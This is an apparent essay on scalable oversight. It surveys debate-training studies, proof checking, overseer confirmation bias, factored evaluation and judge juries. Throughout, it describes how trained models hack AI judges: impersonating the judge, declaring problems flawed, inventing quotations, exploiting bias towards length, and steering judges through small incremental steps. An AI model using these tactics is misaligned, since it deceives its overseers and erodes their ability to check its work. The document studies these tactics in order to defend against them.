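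In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems. A smaller model, Flash Lite, acted as judge and stayed fixed during training. In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and received a reward in proportion to how often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticized the solution before the judge ruled, and received the rest of the reward. The judge always saw the final answer before ruling.

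Without a critic, the writer's reward kept rising while its accuracy went up and then down. It learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert passages in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training.

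With a critic, the writer mostly avoided these habits, though it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge's ability to recognise right answers also held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so can't know when to stop.

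In early runs with no word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they also leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. By the end of training, the critic rarely conceded, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

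The tricks were worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the writer of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the writer reply undid much of the damage, though it had made no difference with the normal judge.

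Learning to fool a judge may also be easier than learning to solve problems. Models trained with the judge earned almost as much reward on new problems as on the training problems, while the model trained with an answer key showed a much larger gap. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a debater that found a good trick could reuse it on other questions.

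In a separate test, a critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, although the same kind of model could quickly learn to recognise correct solutions. So a debater may be able to identify the right answer and still fail to convince the judge of it.

Other training studies also found judge hacking:

- Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. As Kenton and colleagues summarize it, the model that proposed answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They add that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led the researchers to weaken it artificially by limiting the length of its reasoning.
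- Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training more cheaply by generating many arguments and picking the ones that the judge liked best. Where this led to judge hacking, more rounds of debate reduced it.
- Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play prover-estimator debate. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information, even though the rewards followed the theory closely. This is some evidence that training may not find the good strategies in the proofs.

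In each of these designs the judge sees the proposed answer first, and so again knows the conclusion before reading the argument. The tricks the trained models learned were mostly crude, such as bluffing, false quotations and sheer length. None of the reported behaviour resembles Socrates leading his listeners along by small questions, but most of these models had only one or two turns, which would make it hard to lead a judge gradually to a conclusion.

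### The nearest things to a test of staging

None of these experiments compares judges who are given a conclusion in steps with judges who are given the same conclusion outright, though two contain something related.

In one variation of the study by Carro and colleagues, some judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the American ban on supersonic flights, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges didn't know during the debate which conclusion they would judge. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as the judges who answered the debated question, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the rate expected from guessing.

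This suggests that a change of mind about one claim can carry over to another that nobody has argued for, which a staged argument would need. However, each debater had to argue throughout in line with a general position, such as that people have or haven't built working supersonic aircraft, and both questions followed from it fairly directly. The debaters weren't leading anyone towards the second question, and they always had an opponent.

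The other is a small experiment that Kenton and colleagues report among the things that didn't work. They had the model write its solutions as numbered, length-limited steps and trained it without a critic. The idea was that small pieces would be easier for the judge to check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions, and the model eventually hacked the judge more severely.

This is the only result here that compares an argument in small steps with one in ordinary form, and the small steps did worse. But the judge read the whole solution at once, including the final answer, and never had to accept one step before seeing the next. Kenton and colleagues believe that the format took some of the model's effort away from the mathematics, and they didn't examine the solutions closely enough to say how the judge was fooled. The explanation might therefore have little to do with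 how judges respond to steps. Even so, dividing the solution into small pieces that were supposed to be easy to check didn't protect the judge from a model that had learned what the judge would accept.

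## Checking the conclusion separately from the argument

The engineer at the chemical plant would have refused to switch off the cooling alarm if the AI adviser had simply proposed it. That refusal may have been a mistake, but it was also evidence, and an engineer who judges only the steps never gets to use it. One defence is to collect it on purpose:

1. Before hearing any argument, the engineer reads the bare conclusion, "the alarm on the cooling line can be switched off", and writes down how likely it is to be true. A second engineer who will never see the argument can do this instead.
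2. The engineer goes through the adviser's steps and gives a stepwise verdict.
3. A supervisor compares this with the outright verdict.
4. If the two conflict, the alarm stays on while somebody reviews the case.

It helps to ask for probabilities, because a change from 2% to 95% is probably worth investigating, while a change from 45% to 55% isn't.

A second engineer has no earlier answer to stick to, but two engineers may disagree about an alarm for reasons unrelated to the adviser. If they disagree about one alarm in five, about a fifth of the proposals would go to review even if the adviser's arguments had no effect.

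A conflict between the two verdicts doesn't show which one is wrong, so the reviewer needs more evidence. The reviewer can ask the adviser for a different argument that shares no steps with the original, or spend the available time checking the steps that matter most. The reviewer also has to decide how much their separate verdict on the conclusion should count against an argument with no visible flaw, which is an old question in philosophy.

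### Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion

A sceptic might argue that you can't rule out that you are dreaming, and that unless you can, you don't know there is a pencil in front of you. It follows that you don't know there is a pencil. The philosopher G. E. Moore replied to arguments of this kind that he did know about the pencil, so at least one premise had to be false. This reply is legitimate because a valid argument shows only that its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, which leaves open whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

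Rejecting a conclusion while still finding each step likely is easier when the argument is long. Suppose the engineer is certain that the adviser's 20 steps together imply the conclusion, but gives the conclusion only a 2% chance. The engineer's doubts about the steps must then add up to at least 98%, or about 5% per step on average. An engineer who began 97% sure of each step only has to drop to about 95%. If the argument had two steps, the average doubt would have to be at least 49%, so the engineer would have to seriously doubt at least one of them.

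David Lewis defined a "Moorean fact" as something we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument to the contrary. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, starts from this definition and asks when it is reasonable to reject an argument that looks flawless, and when it is dogmatic. Kelly defends keeping our judgements about particular cases when they clash with general principles. On this view, if a sceptic's principle about what knowledge requires implies that we don't know the pencil in front of us exists, we should reject the principle.

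Some philosophers think this gives common sense too much protection. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, by Susanna Rinard, starts from the fact that science has often overturned common sense, for example by showing that the ground under our feet is moving. Scientific arguments rely on philosophical assumptions, such as a view about how to choose between theories that fit the same data. If the scientific argument succeeds, these assumptions must deserve more belief than the common-sense view they helped to overturn. A purely philosophical argument with equally good premises could then succeed too. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails.

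Rinard's argument seems right, but Moore's reply still works in many cases. Her argument means that we can't accept a conclusion merely because it is common sense, and that we have to compare it with the premises each time. The engineer's view of the alarm is much weaker than Moore's view of the pencil, because it might come from years of experience with cooling lines or from an unexamined habit.

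Kelly has also written about the opposite ideal of following the argument where it leads, which goes back to Socrates. In *Online Papers*, Kelly describes this ideal as a kind of "modalized reasonableness". Roughly, your beliefs must fit the evidence you have, and you must also be someone who would have believed something else if the evidence had been different. A person who rejects a particular argument can still meet this standard, but only if they would have accepted some other possible argument.

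The engineer could also write down, next to the outright verdict, what would change it, such as a test in which the second sensor triggers a shutdown within a minute. If the adviser's steps include that test, the engineer has a good reason to change the verdict. If the engineer can't think of anything that would change it, someone else should probably give the verdict.

### Arguments that convince whether or not they are true

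In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends people who refuse to be argued out of their beliefs. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient world and found it so convincing that he barely bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read the rebuttals, he couldn't believe he had been fooled. Then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds.

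Alexander came to doubt these theories by reading other cranks, who all made apparently overwhelming cases but contradicted each other. Noah's Flood can't have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments were wrong, and he had found nearly all of them convincing, so his being convinced was very little evidence that an argument was right. He decided to trust the professors of archaeology. He says that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the correct response is to ignore how convincing they sound and keep your earlier opinion.

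He thinks this is the right policy for most people most of the time, though he trusts his own reasoning outside a few fields known for deceptive arguments. He also admits that the people who do follow arguments, though more likely to become Velikovskians or terrorists, are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

An overseer can copy the way Alexander found out he was easy to fool. The plant could ask the adviser to argue in 20 steps that the alarm is essential, and show this argument to an engineer who hasn't seen the opposing one. If both engineers accept every step in the argument they see, at least one has accepted a chain that leads to a false conclusion. Repeating this for 50 alarms would give a fair idea of how often engineers accept such chains.

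### How often a false conclusion gets a passing chain

Alexander's remark describes an extreme case, in which false conclusions get convincing arguments as often as true ones. Other cases need a calculation. Call a chain "passing" if the judge accepts every step. Suppose the judge gives a conclusion a 2% chance before hearing the argument, and that a true conclusion would get a passing chain 95% of the time. If a false one would get a passing chain a fraction $f$ of the time, then by Bayes' theorem

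$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times f}$$

For example, if 20 out of 1,000 conclusions of this kind are true, about 19 of the true ones get a passing chain. The table shows how many false ones also get one.

| False conclusions that get a passing chain | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Chance that a passing conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|
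| 30% | 19 | 294 | 6% |
| 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 2% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1 | 95% |

So the same argument, with the same 20 steps accepted, should leave one judge 6% confident in the conclusion and another 95% confident. The difference comes entirely from how often a false conclusion could get through all 20 steps. The 95% pass rate for true conclusions hardly matters, since raising it to 100% would only move the top row from 6.1% to 6.4%.

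The table also shows why a conflict should lead to a review rather than an automatic rejection. Rejecting every conclusion that conflicts with the outright verdict would avoid 294 mistakes in the top row but only one in the bottom row, and in each row it would also reject 19 true conclusions.

A judge can't work out $f$, the chance that a false conclusion comes with an argument that passes, by examining the steps more closely, because it depends on the arguer. Suppose any single chain for a false conclusion has a 0.1% chance of passing, but the adviser can privately try 1,000 different chains on a copy of the judge and present one that works. If the attempts are independent, $f$ rises to 63%, and a pass should raise the judge's confidence in the conclusion from 2% to only about 3%. An adviser trained to win the judge's approval has in effect already done this search during training.

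One of the debate experiments gives a rough idea of how high $f$ can be for people. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions on COVID-19 claims, 84% of judges ended up agreeing with a single adviser who was right, and 63% with one who was wrong. If acceptance of a staged argument were no more informative than that, it would raise the probability of a conclusion from 2% to less than 3%. Those judges often agreed with the adviser from the start, so these figures don't cleanly measure the argument's effect.

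Developers could measure $f$ for a particular judge and adviser by testing the pair on conclusions already known to be false. If none of them pass, about 150 false conclusions would be enough to show with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 2%, and about 3,000 would be enough to show that it is below 0.1%. The adviser would have to be trying to win, because weak arguments would make the judge look much safer than they are.

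### A surprising theorem and a sign error

In mathematics, $f$ can be extremely low, and events in late 2026 showed what a judge should do when it is. They concerned the work needed to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns each. The school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries.

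Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, and Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) treated this as the goal. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. With that exponent, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows takes about a billion operations, ignoring constant factors, instead of the hoped-for 100 million.

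The proof is a staged argument that runs to 111 pages. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it assumes that some method has an exponent below 9/4 and uses that method to repeatedly compress networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the networks become smaller than a separate result allows, so no such method exists. Hardly anyone could keep the whole argument in mind while deciding whether to believe the conclusion.

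A specialist who expected the exponent to be 2 should still accept 9/4, because the proof didn't have to convince a person. OpenAI wrote it for the proof checker Lean. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, independently rebuilt the roughly 258,000 lines of Lean code and ran the result through two separate checkers, both of which accepted it. Suppose a false theorem would pass these checks once in 100,000 times, an invented but plausible figure. Then even someone who had given 9/4 one chance in 1,000 should now be about 99% sure of it.

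Human work also supports half of the theorem, the claim that matrices can be multiplied this fast. OpenAI had published that claim in October, and Maier lists several researchers who then proved it in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for human readers. The other half, which rules out anything faster, was more surprising, and the evidence for it comes mainly from Lean.

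Like other programs, proof checkers have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding them, including in the part of Lean that everything else relies on. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. A translation of that checker into another programming language guards against faults in Lean's own compiler. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people use several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will not be in another. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to run it through several checkers. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

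By comparison, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on algebraic geometry because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It had published them the day before, on 6 October 2026, among 722 mathematics papers. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. The withdrawal shows that these arguments didn't work, but not that their conclusions were false.

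When a manuscript hasn't been carefully checked, an expert's judgment of whether the conclusion itself is true still deserves a lot of weight. Experts who read a paper quickly might miss the fatal error in one false result out of 20. In that case, if they gave a result a 2% chance of being true before reading the paper, finding nothing wrong should raise that only to 28%. An expert who thinks "that can't be right" has a good reason to go back and check the math for sign errors.

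### Checking what the formal statement says

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven tiny files that all build successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Stricter automatic checks catch three of these six. The other three pass every automatic check, including a separate checker, because the file changes what some word or symbol means. Only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the change.

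An honest mismatch is more common. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns readers to run several tests before relying on AI-written code. According to a passage from that post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in around 38 of 290 cases. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, so a reader who assumed this from "comes with Lean code" would not have been misled by OpenAI.

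The formal statement of the matrix theorem is in a short file, which Maier found readable. It allows methods that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit of work, and gives the best possible exponent as 9/4. The paper's theorem also allows division. This difference doesn't affect the exponent in the usual cases, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed without changing it, at least over infinite number systems. The Lean code also leaves out the paper's exact bound for each matrix size.

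With proof checking, people no longer have to judge 258,000 lines of steps, but they do have to read the conclusion slowly, on its own, and check whether it means what everyone thinks it means. People skip this check in a staged argument. Nobody can yet divide the work this way for the cooling alarm. A proof checker can't derive "the second sensor covers the same pipe" from axioms, so someone has to go and look at the pipe.

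### Overseers who have already seen the answer

The procedure asks for an outright verdict from someone who hasn't heard the argument. It is just as important that this person doesn't know the adviser's conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people checked an AI model's answers, knowing that the model was usually but not always right.

The first study had 192 participants. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered with a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5 freely, then answered again. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it got three of the four questions right. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation. They would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's direct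 answers.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half did, and they were right more often on questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some support for asking the adviser to argue both sides, though the researchers hadn't planned the separate comparison on questions the model got wrong.

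In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's own answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would help little against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

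The second study gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each, over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants gave a probability at the start, again after reading GPT-4's answer and explanation, and again after their research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got a list of questions to look into, generated by GPT-4.

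The list of suggested questions didn't help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better on average than if they had accepted every answer without reading it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to steer a layperson's research in a useful direction.

More worryingly, people on average became more confident in an answer after researching it, whether it was right or wrong, although less so when it was wrong. Someone who knows nothing about Lojban should start out about 75% confident in an answer from a source that is right 75% of the time. Good research should then raise that figure when the answer is right and lower it when it is wrong. Confidence rose in both cases even among the 39 people in a later wave who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

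Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. That would be a serious weakness in anyone judging a staged argument. GPT-4's explanations worked through a question piece by piece, and a wrong explanation can still contain several true pieces. An overseer who looks up five claims and finds them all correct has learned little if a wrong argument would also have contained those five.

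Bias may not be the full explanation, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong might also be ones on which the internet is misleading. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time, so seeing the answer didn't clearly make people less accurate. It may have made their scores more alike. The two best of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%.

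Recchia and colleagues also describe an "implicit consultancy effect", in which an overseer is biased because they can guess what the model would say. If the second engineer hears that "the AI thinks we can do without the cooling alarm", their outright verdict is no longer independent. It would be better to give this engineer a list of ten alarms and ask how safe it is to switch off each one, so that they don't know which one the adviser has been arguing about.

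### When the outright verdict is no help

The comparison works only if the person giving the outright verdict knows something about the question. Participants in the first study started at 55%, barely better than a coin toss. Suppose a plant sends every conflict between an overseer like this and an adviser who is right 75% of the time to a perfect reviewer. If the questions have two possible answers, and the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, the results would be:

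| Overseer's accuracy when judging outright | Answers sent to review | Adviser's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 48% | 55% |
| 75% | 38% | 75% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% |

In the top row, the reviewer checks nearly half the answers and catches just over half the errors, which is hardly better than checking answers at random. In the bottom row, the reviewer checks fewer answers and catches nearly all the errors. On the hard questions that scalable oversight is meant for, overseers will often be closer to the top row.

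This problem will probably get worse. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Part of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. As models learn more, there will be fewer questions where the person knows something the model doesn't. People may stay able to give an outright verdict longest on questions about what people want or will tolerate, such as how much risk is acceptable at the plant.

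Where people already have a view, the check protects their mistakes. The outright verdict will always contradict a true conclusion that everyone finds absurd and match a false one that everyone already believes. If referees could have rejected the matrix theorem based on what most experts expected, they might well have done so.

Keeping records would limit this damage. If reviewers find that the steps were right in 19 of 20 conflicts, the plant's engineers are too suspicious of proposals to remove alarms, and their outright verdicts should count for less. If the steps were right in only one of 20, those verdicts deserve more weight than the adviser's arguments. This takes time, and reviewers need another way to find out the truth, such as testing the second sensor.

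An adviser can also avoid conflicts by never stating a conclusion that sounds bad. If it proposes raising the alarm setting one degree at a time, each proposal could pass an outright check. The outright question therefore has to cover the whole change since the last full review. Here, a second engineer should hear only that the alarm used to go off at 60°C and would now go off at 80°C.

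## Dividing the checking among several judges

An outright verdict is useful because the person who gives it hasn't heard the argument. Having different people judge the steps could help for a similar reason. The plant could send each of the adviser's 20 steps about the cooling line to a different engineer, who judges that step without seeing the others. Researchers call this factored evaluation. An engineer who sees only step 20 hasn't agreed to any earlier step, so the adviser has no concession to quote back at them.

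How much dividing the checking helps depends on how much harm earlier concessions do, and most of the evidence on that is about favours rather than arguments. Dividing the work also makes it possible to check every step of a long argument. One false step among 1,000 can stay hidden because no single judge has time to check them all, but 1,000 judges working at once would. They would still find the false step only if it looks false on its own. When an argument rests on "A" and "if A, then F", and nobody knows whether A is true, a judge who sees either claim alone has no reason to reject it.

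### What a judge of one step misses

Dividing the steps can make some other problems worse. If 20 engineers each report 97% confidence, all of them will think their part is fine, and somebody else has to multiply the figures. If the adviser asks 20 engineers in turn to raise the alarm setting by one degree, each may approve, and none of them will know that it started at 60°C, which a single engineer might have remembered. It would be safer to ask each engineer whether a particular setting is safe, without mentioning the previous one.

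The biggest loss is that nobody checks whether the steps together support the conclusion. All 20 statements about the cooling line could be true and still leave out the one failure the alarm guards against. The plant could add a twenty-first engineer, who assumes that all the steps are true and judges whether the conclusion follows. But that engineer has to think about the whole argument at once, which dividing the work was supposed to avoid.

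Judges also make mistakes. If each engineer wrongly rejects a true step 5% of the time, a sound argument of 20 steps is accepted only 36% of the time. Having three engineers vote on each step would raise that to 86%, if their mistakes are independent, but it takes 60 verdicts instead of 20. The work is also dull, and in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that people who audit material that is nearly all fine struggle to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure.

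### Film reviews, one step at a time

The research organisation Ought reported an early test of factored evaluation in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). One person read a whole film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. They supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotes. A second reader added quotes meant to undermine each step.

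The judges hadn't read the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotes. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and checked the link between them by saying how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

The main analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, with about four steps each and at least four judges per step. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Under a strict passing rule, where one very low rating could fail a step, it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Under a more lenient rule, it accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones.

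The result under the strict rule looks good for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting falsehoods, but the researchers chose that rule after seeing the data. They describe the method as brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same step. On average, judges also leaned towards believing most of the steps, including those the experts thought were false.

Requiring every step to pass doesn't stop small doubts from adding up either. If four independent steps each have a 60% chance of being true, each passes a test of "more likely than not", but the chance that all four are true is 13%.

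Under the lenient rule, the method wrongly accepted nine claims. For eight of them, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. They didn't show that the politics pleased the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second reader couldn't point it out because no quote from the review could show that the evidence was missing.

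Short extracts could also mislead judges. The quotes supporting a claim that a film was about high-school activists referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered through the text and too long to fit in a 200-character rebuttal.

Ought didn't include a group in which one judge went through all the steps, so the experiment can't show whether dividing the steps among judges protected them from being gradually misled. The separation was also imperfect, because many participants judged several steps of the same argument. The researchers asked participants whether this had affected them and left out the judgements of those who said it had.

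The researchers hoped to move on to deeper arguments about whole collections of books. One of them, Evans, announced the results in a forum post, and a reader later asked in the comments what had become of the programme and what that implied for this approach to AI safety. Ought turned to splitting up tasks for language models, and much of the newer work on judging steps uses models as judges.

### A different judge for each kind of step

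Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that checks informal proofs with several language models. One model rewrites a proposed solution as a list of what is known so far, followed by a series of changes to that list. Each change needs one justification, which can be a known result, a calculation or a fact stated in the problem. One judge redoes the calculations, another checks that cited results exist and apply, and a third looks for the stated facts in the problem. A fourth checks the opening list, where a convenient assumption could otherwise go unnoticed.

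The central rule is that the justification must account for everything that changed. Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by $x$, which is allowed only if $x$ isn't zero. If the proof is written in ordinary prose, a reader may not notice that nobody has shown this. Under the rule, "$x$ is not zero" has to be on the list before the division, and a judge has to ask what justified adding it.

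The researchers tested the system on 185 expert-level problems. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 were right (91.4%). Models that judged whole solutions were about as accurate when they accepted a similar number of answers. A second test used 95 proofs containing deliberate errors, and there the specialised judges did better:

| Error in the proof | Specialised judges caught | Judges of the whole proof caught |
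|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Made-up citation | 100% | 90% |
| All errors, including the two kinds below | 94.7% | 83.2% |

There was no difference for arithmetic mistakes or for real theorems applied wrongly. The researchers had predicted this, because rewriting a proof exposes unstated premises but doesn't make wrong numbers easier to spot.

Staged arguments can also hide premises. The adviser could go from "a second sensor covers the same pipe" to "the crew would still get a warning" without establishing that the second sensor is connected to anything. A judge who has to account for everything new in the second statement is more likely to ask whether the sensor is connected.

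However, each of these judges saw the whole proof, even though it ruled on only one step. The test therefore provides evidence for asking judges narrow questions, but little evidence about whether to hide the rest of the proof from them. Also, nobody had trained the writer of the proofs to get past these particular judges.

Saldivar and Slivinski also identify errors that the method can't detect. If a term's meaning shifts gradually, and the justification for each step is acceptable on its own, no judge sees a change to object to. The dishonest debater in the OpenAI experiments switched between two meanings of "the iceberg" in this way.

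The design also includes a filter that overrules a judge's rejection if every objection is fussy. Without it, the system would presumably reject many good informal proofs. But the filter could let small errors through, because it checks one rejection at a time and 20 objections that are each too small to matter could still matter together.

### When the parts are true and the whole is false

Suppose the adviser claims that the second sensor will warn the crew if the pump loses power. According to one page of the plant's manual, the sensor runs on circuit 4, and according to another, so does the pump. The pages contradict the claim only when read together, because a failure of circuit 4 would stop the pump and disable the sensor. An engineer who only checks that the pipe has a second sensor will accept the claim.

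Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, gave language models claims with this kind of flaw. The most prominent part of each claim was true, but a less prominent part conflicted with the evidence, and the model often had to combine two pieces of evidence to find the conflict. There were about 200 such claims for each of three kinds of evidence: clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For all three kinds, all eight commercial models in the main comparison accepted these claims more often than ordinary false ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of the partly true ones. GPT-5.4's rate dropped much less, from 92.5% to 87.7%.

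To test whether the models had simply overlooked the relevant facts, the researchers listed those facts for them. This did not consistently improve the models' performance, but explaining how the facts fitted together helped. So the models' difficulty was in combining facts, and when an argument is divided among separate judges, no judge has the task of combining them.

These models could see all the evidence, so the study doesn't measure how separate judges would do. But separate judges would start with less.

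Telling a model to split the claim into subclaims before judging didn't solve the problem. Splitting made Gemini 3.0 Flash even stricter when it was told to accept only claims with full support, and more lenient when it was told to reject only claims that the evidence contradicted. In both cases, the model made fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other, and it got no better at telling true claims from false ones.

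### When more judges help

An overseer can also give several judges the same question, rather than a different step each, and take a vote. *AI safety via debate* suggested in 2018 that a majority of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* sets out the classical model, in which every juror has the same chance of being right and their mistakes are independent. If that chance is above 50%, a larger jury is more accurate, because the mistakes of a few jurors rarely add up to a majority.

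The table shows what happens when these conditions fail. In the third column, all the judges make the same mistake on 15% of the questions, and their mistakes on the rest are independent.

| Judges voting | Each right 80% of the time, independent mistakes | Each right 80% of the time, shared mistakes on 15% of questions | Each right 40% of the time, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
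| 3 | 90% | 84% | 35% |
| 11 | 99% | 85% | 25% |

When judges share mistakes, the jury is right at most 85% of the time, however large it is. In the last column, something about the questions makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right, and adding judges makes the verdict less accurate.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous when a debater is dishonest. In recursive debate, the debater writes many of the subclaims, so it can steer away from typical questions and towards the 15% on which every judge is wrong. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. According to Carro and colleagues' account of that paper, good average accuracy isn't enough, because a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could lead it to.

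Debaters seem able to exploit people's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that verdicts shifted towards the side that did so. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, though the groups were small. Judges whose explanations mentioned that an argument played on biases were not measurably more accurate, so recognising such arguments may not offer much protection.

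Shared mistakes already limit juries of language models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best member alone, and cost three times as much to run. The gain was small because the top judges got mostly the same questions wrong. Two of the three judges in that jury were versions of the same model, Phi-4. Letting models debate the verdict among themselves made them slightly less accurate than their strongest member.

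In experiments by Carro and colleagues, voting worked best for people but didn't significantly help language models. The panels that gained from discussion combined different models with different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered. The researchers didn't test voting with such panels.

A plant that wants a useful jury should therefore look for people who would be wrong for different reasons. Five engineers from the same night shift might all dislike the alarm because it wakes them up. An inspector from the insurance company probably knows less about the cooling line, but won't have that reason to dislike the alarm.

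Nearly everyone shares some biases, and no choice of jurors removes those. Irving discusses them in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which says a debate is safe only if people don't make too many errors in unknown places. Designers who know that people trust backup sensors too much can consult people about something else or train the judges differently, but if they don't know, they can't detect the error from a unanimous verdict. UK AISI still lists pooling judges, weighting them by confidence and letting them talk first as open research questions.

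### Someone who watches the conversation

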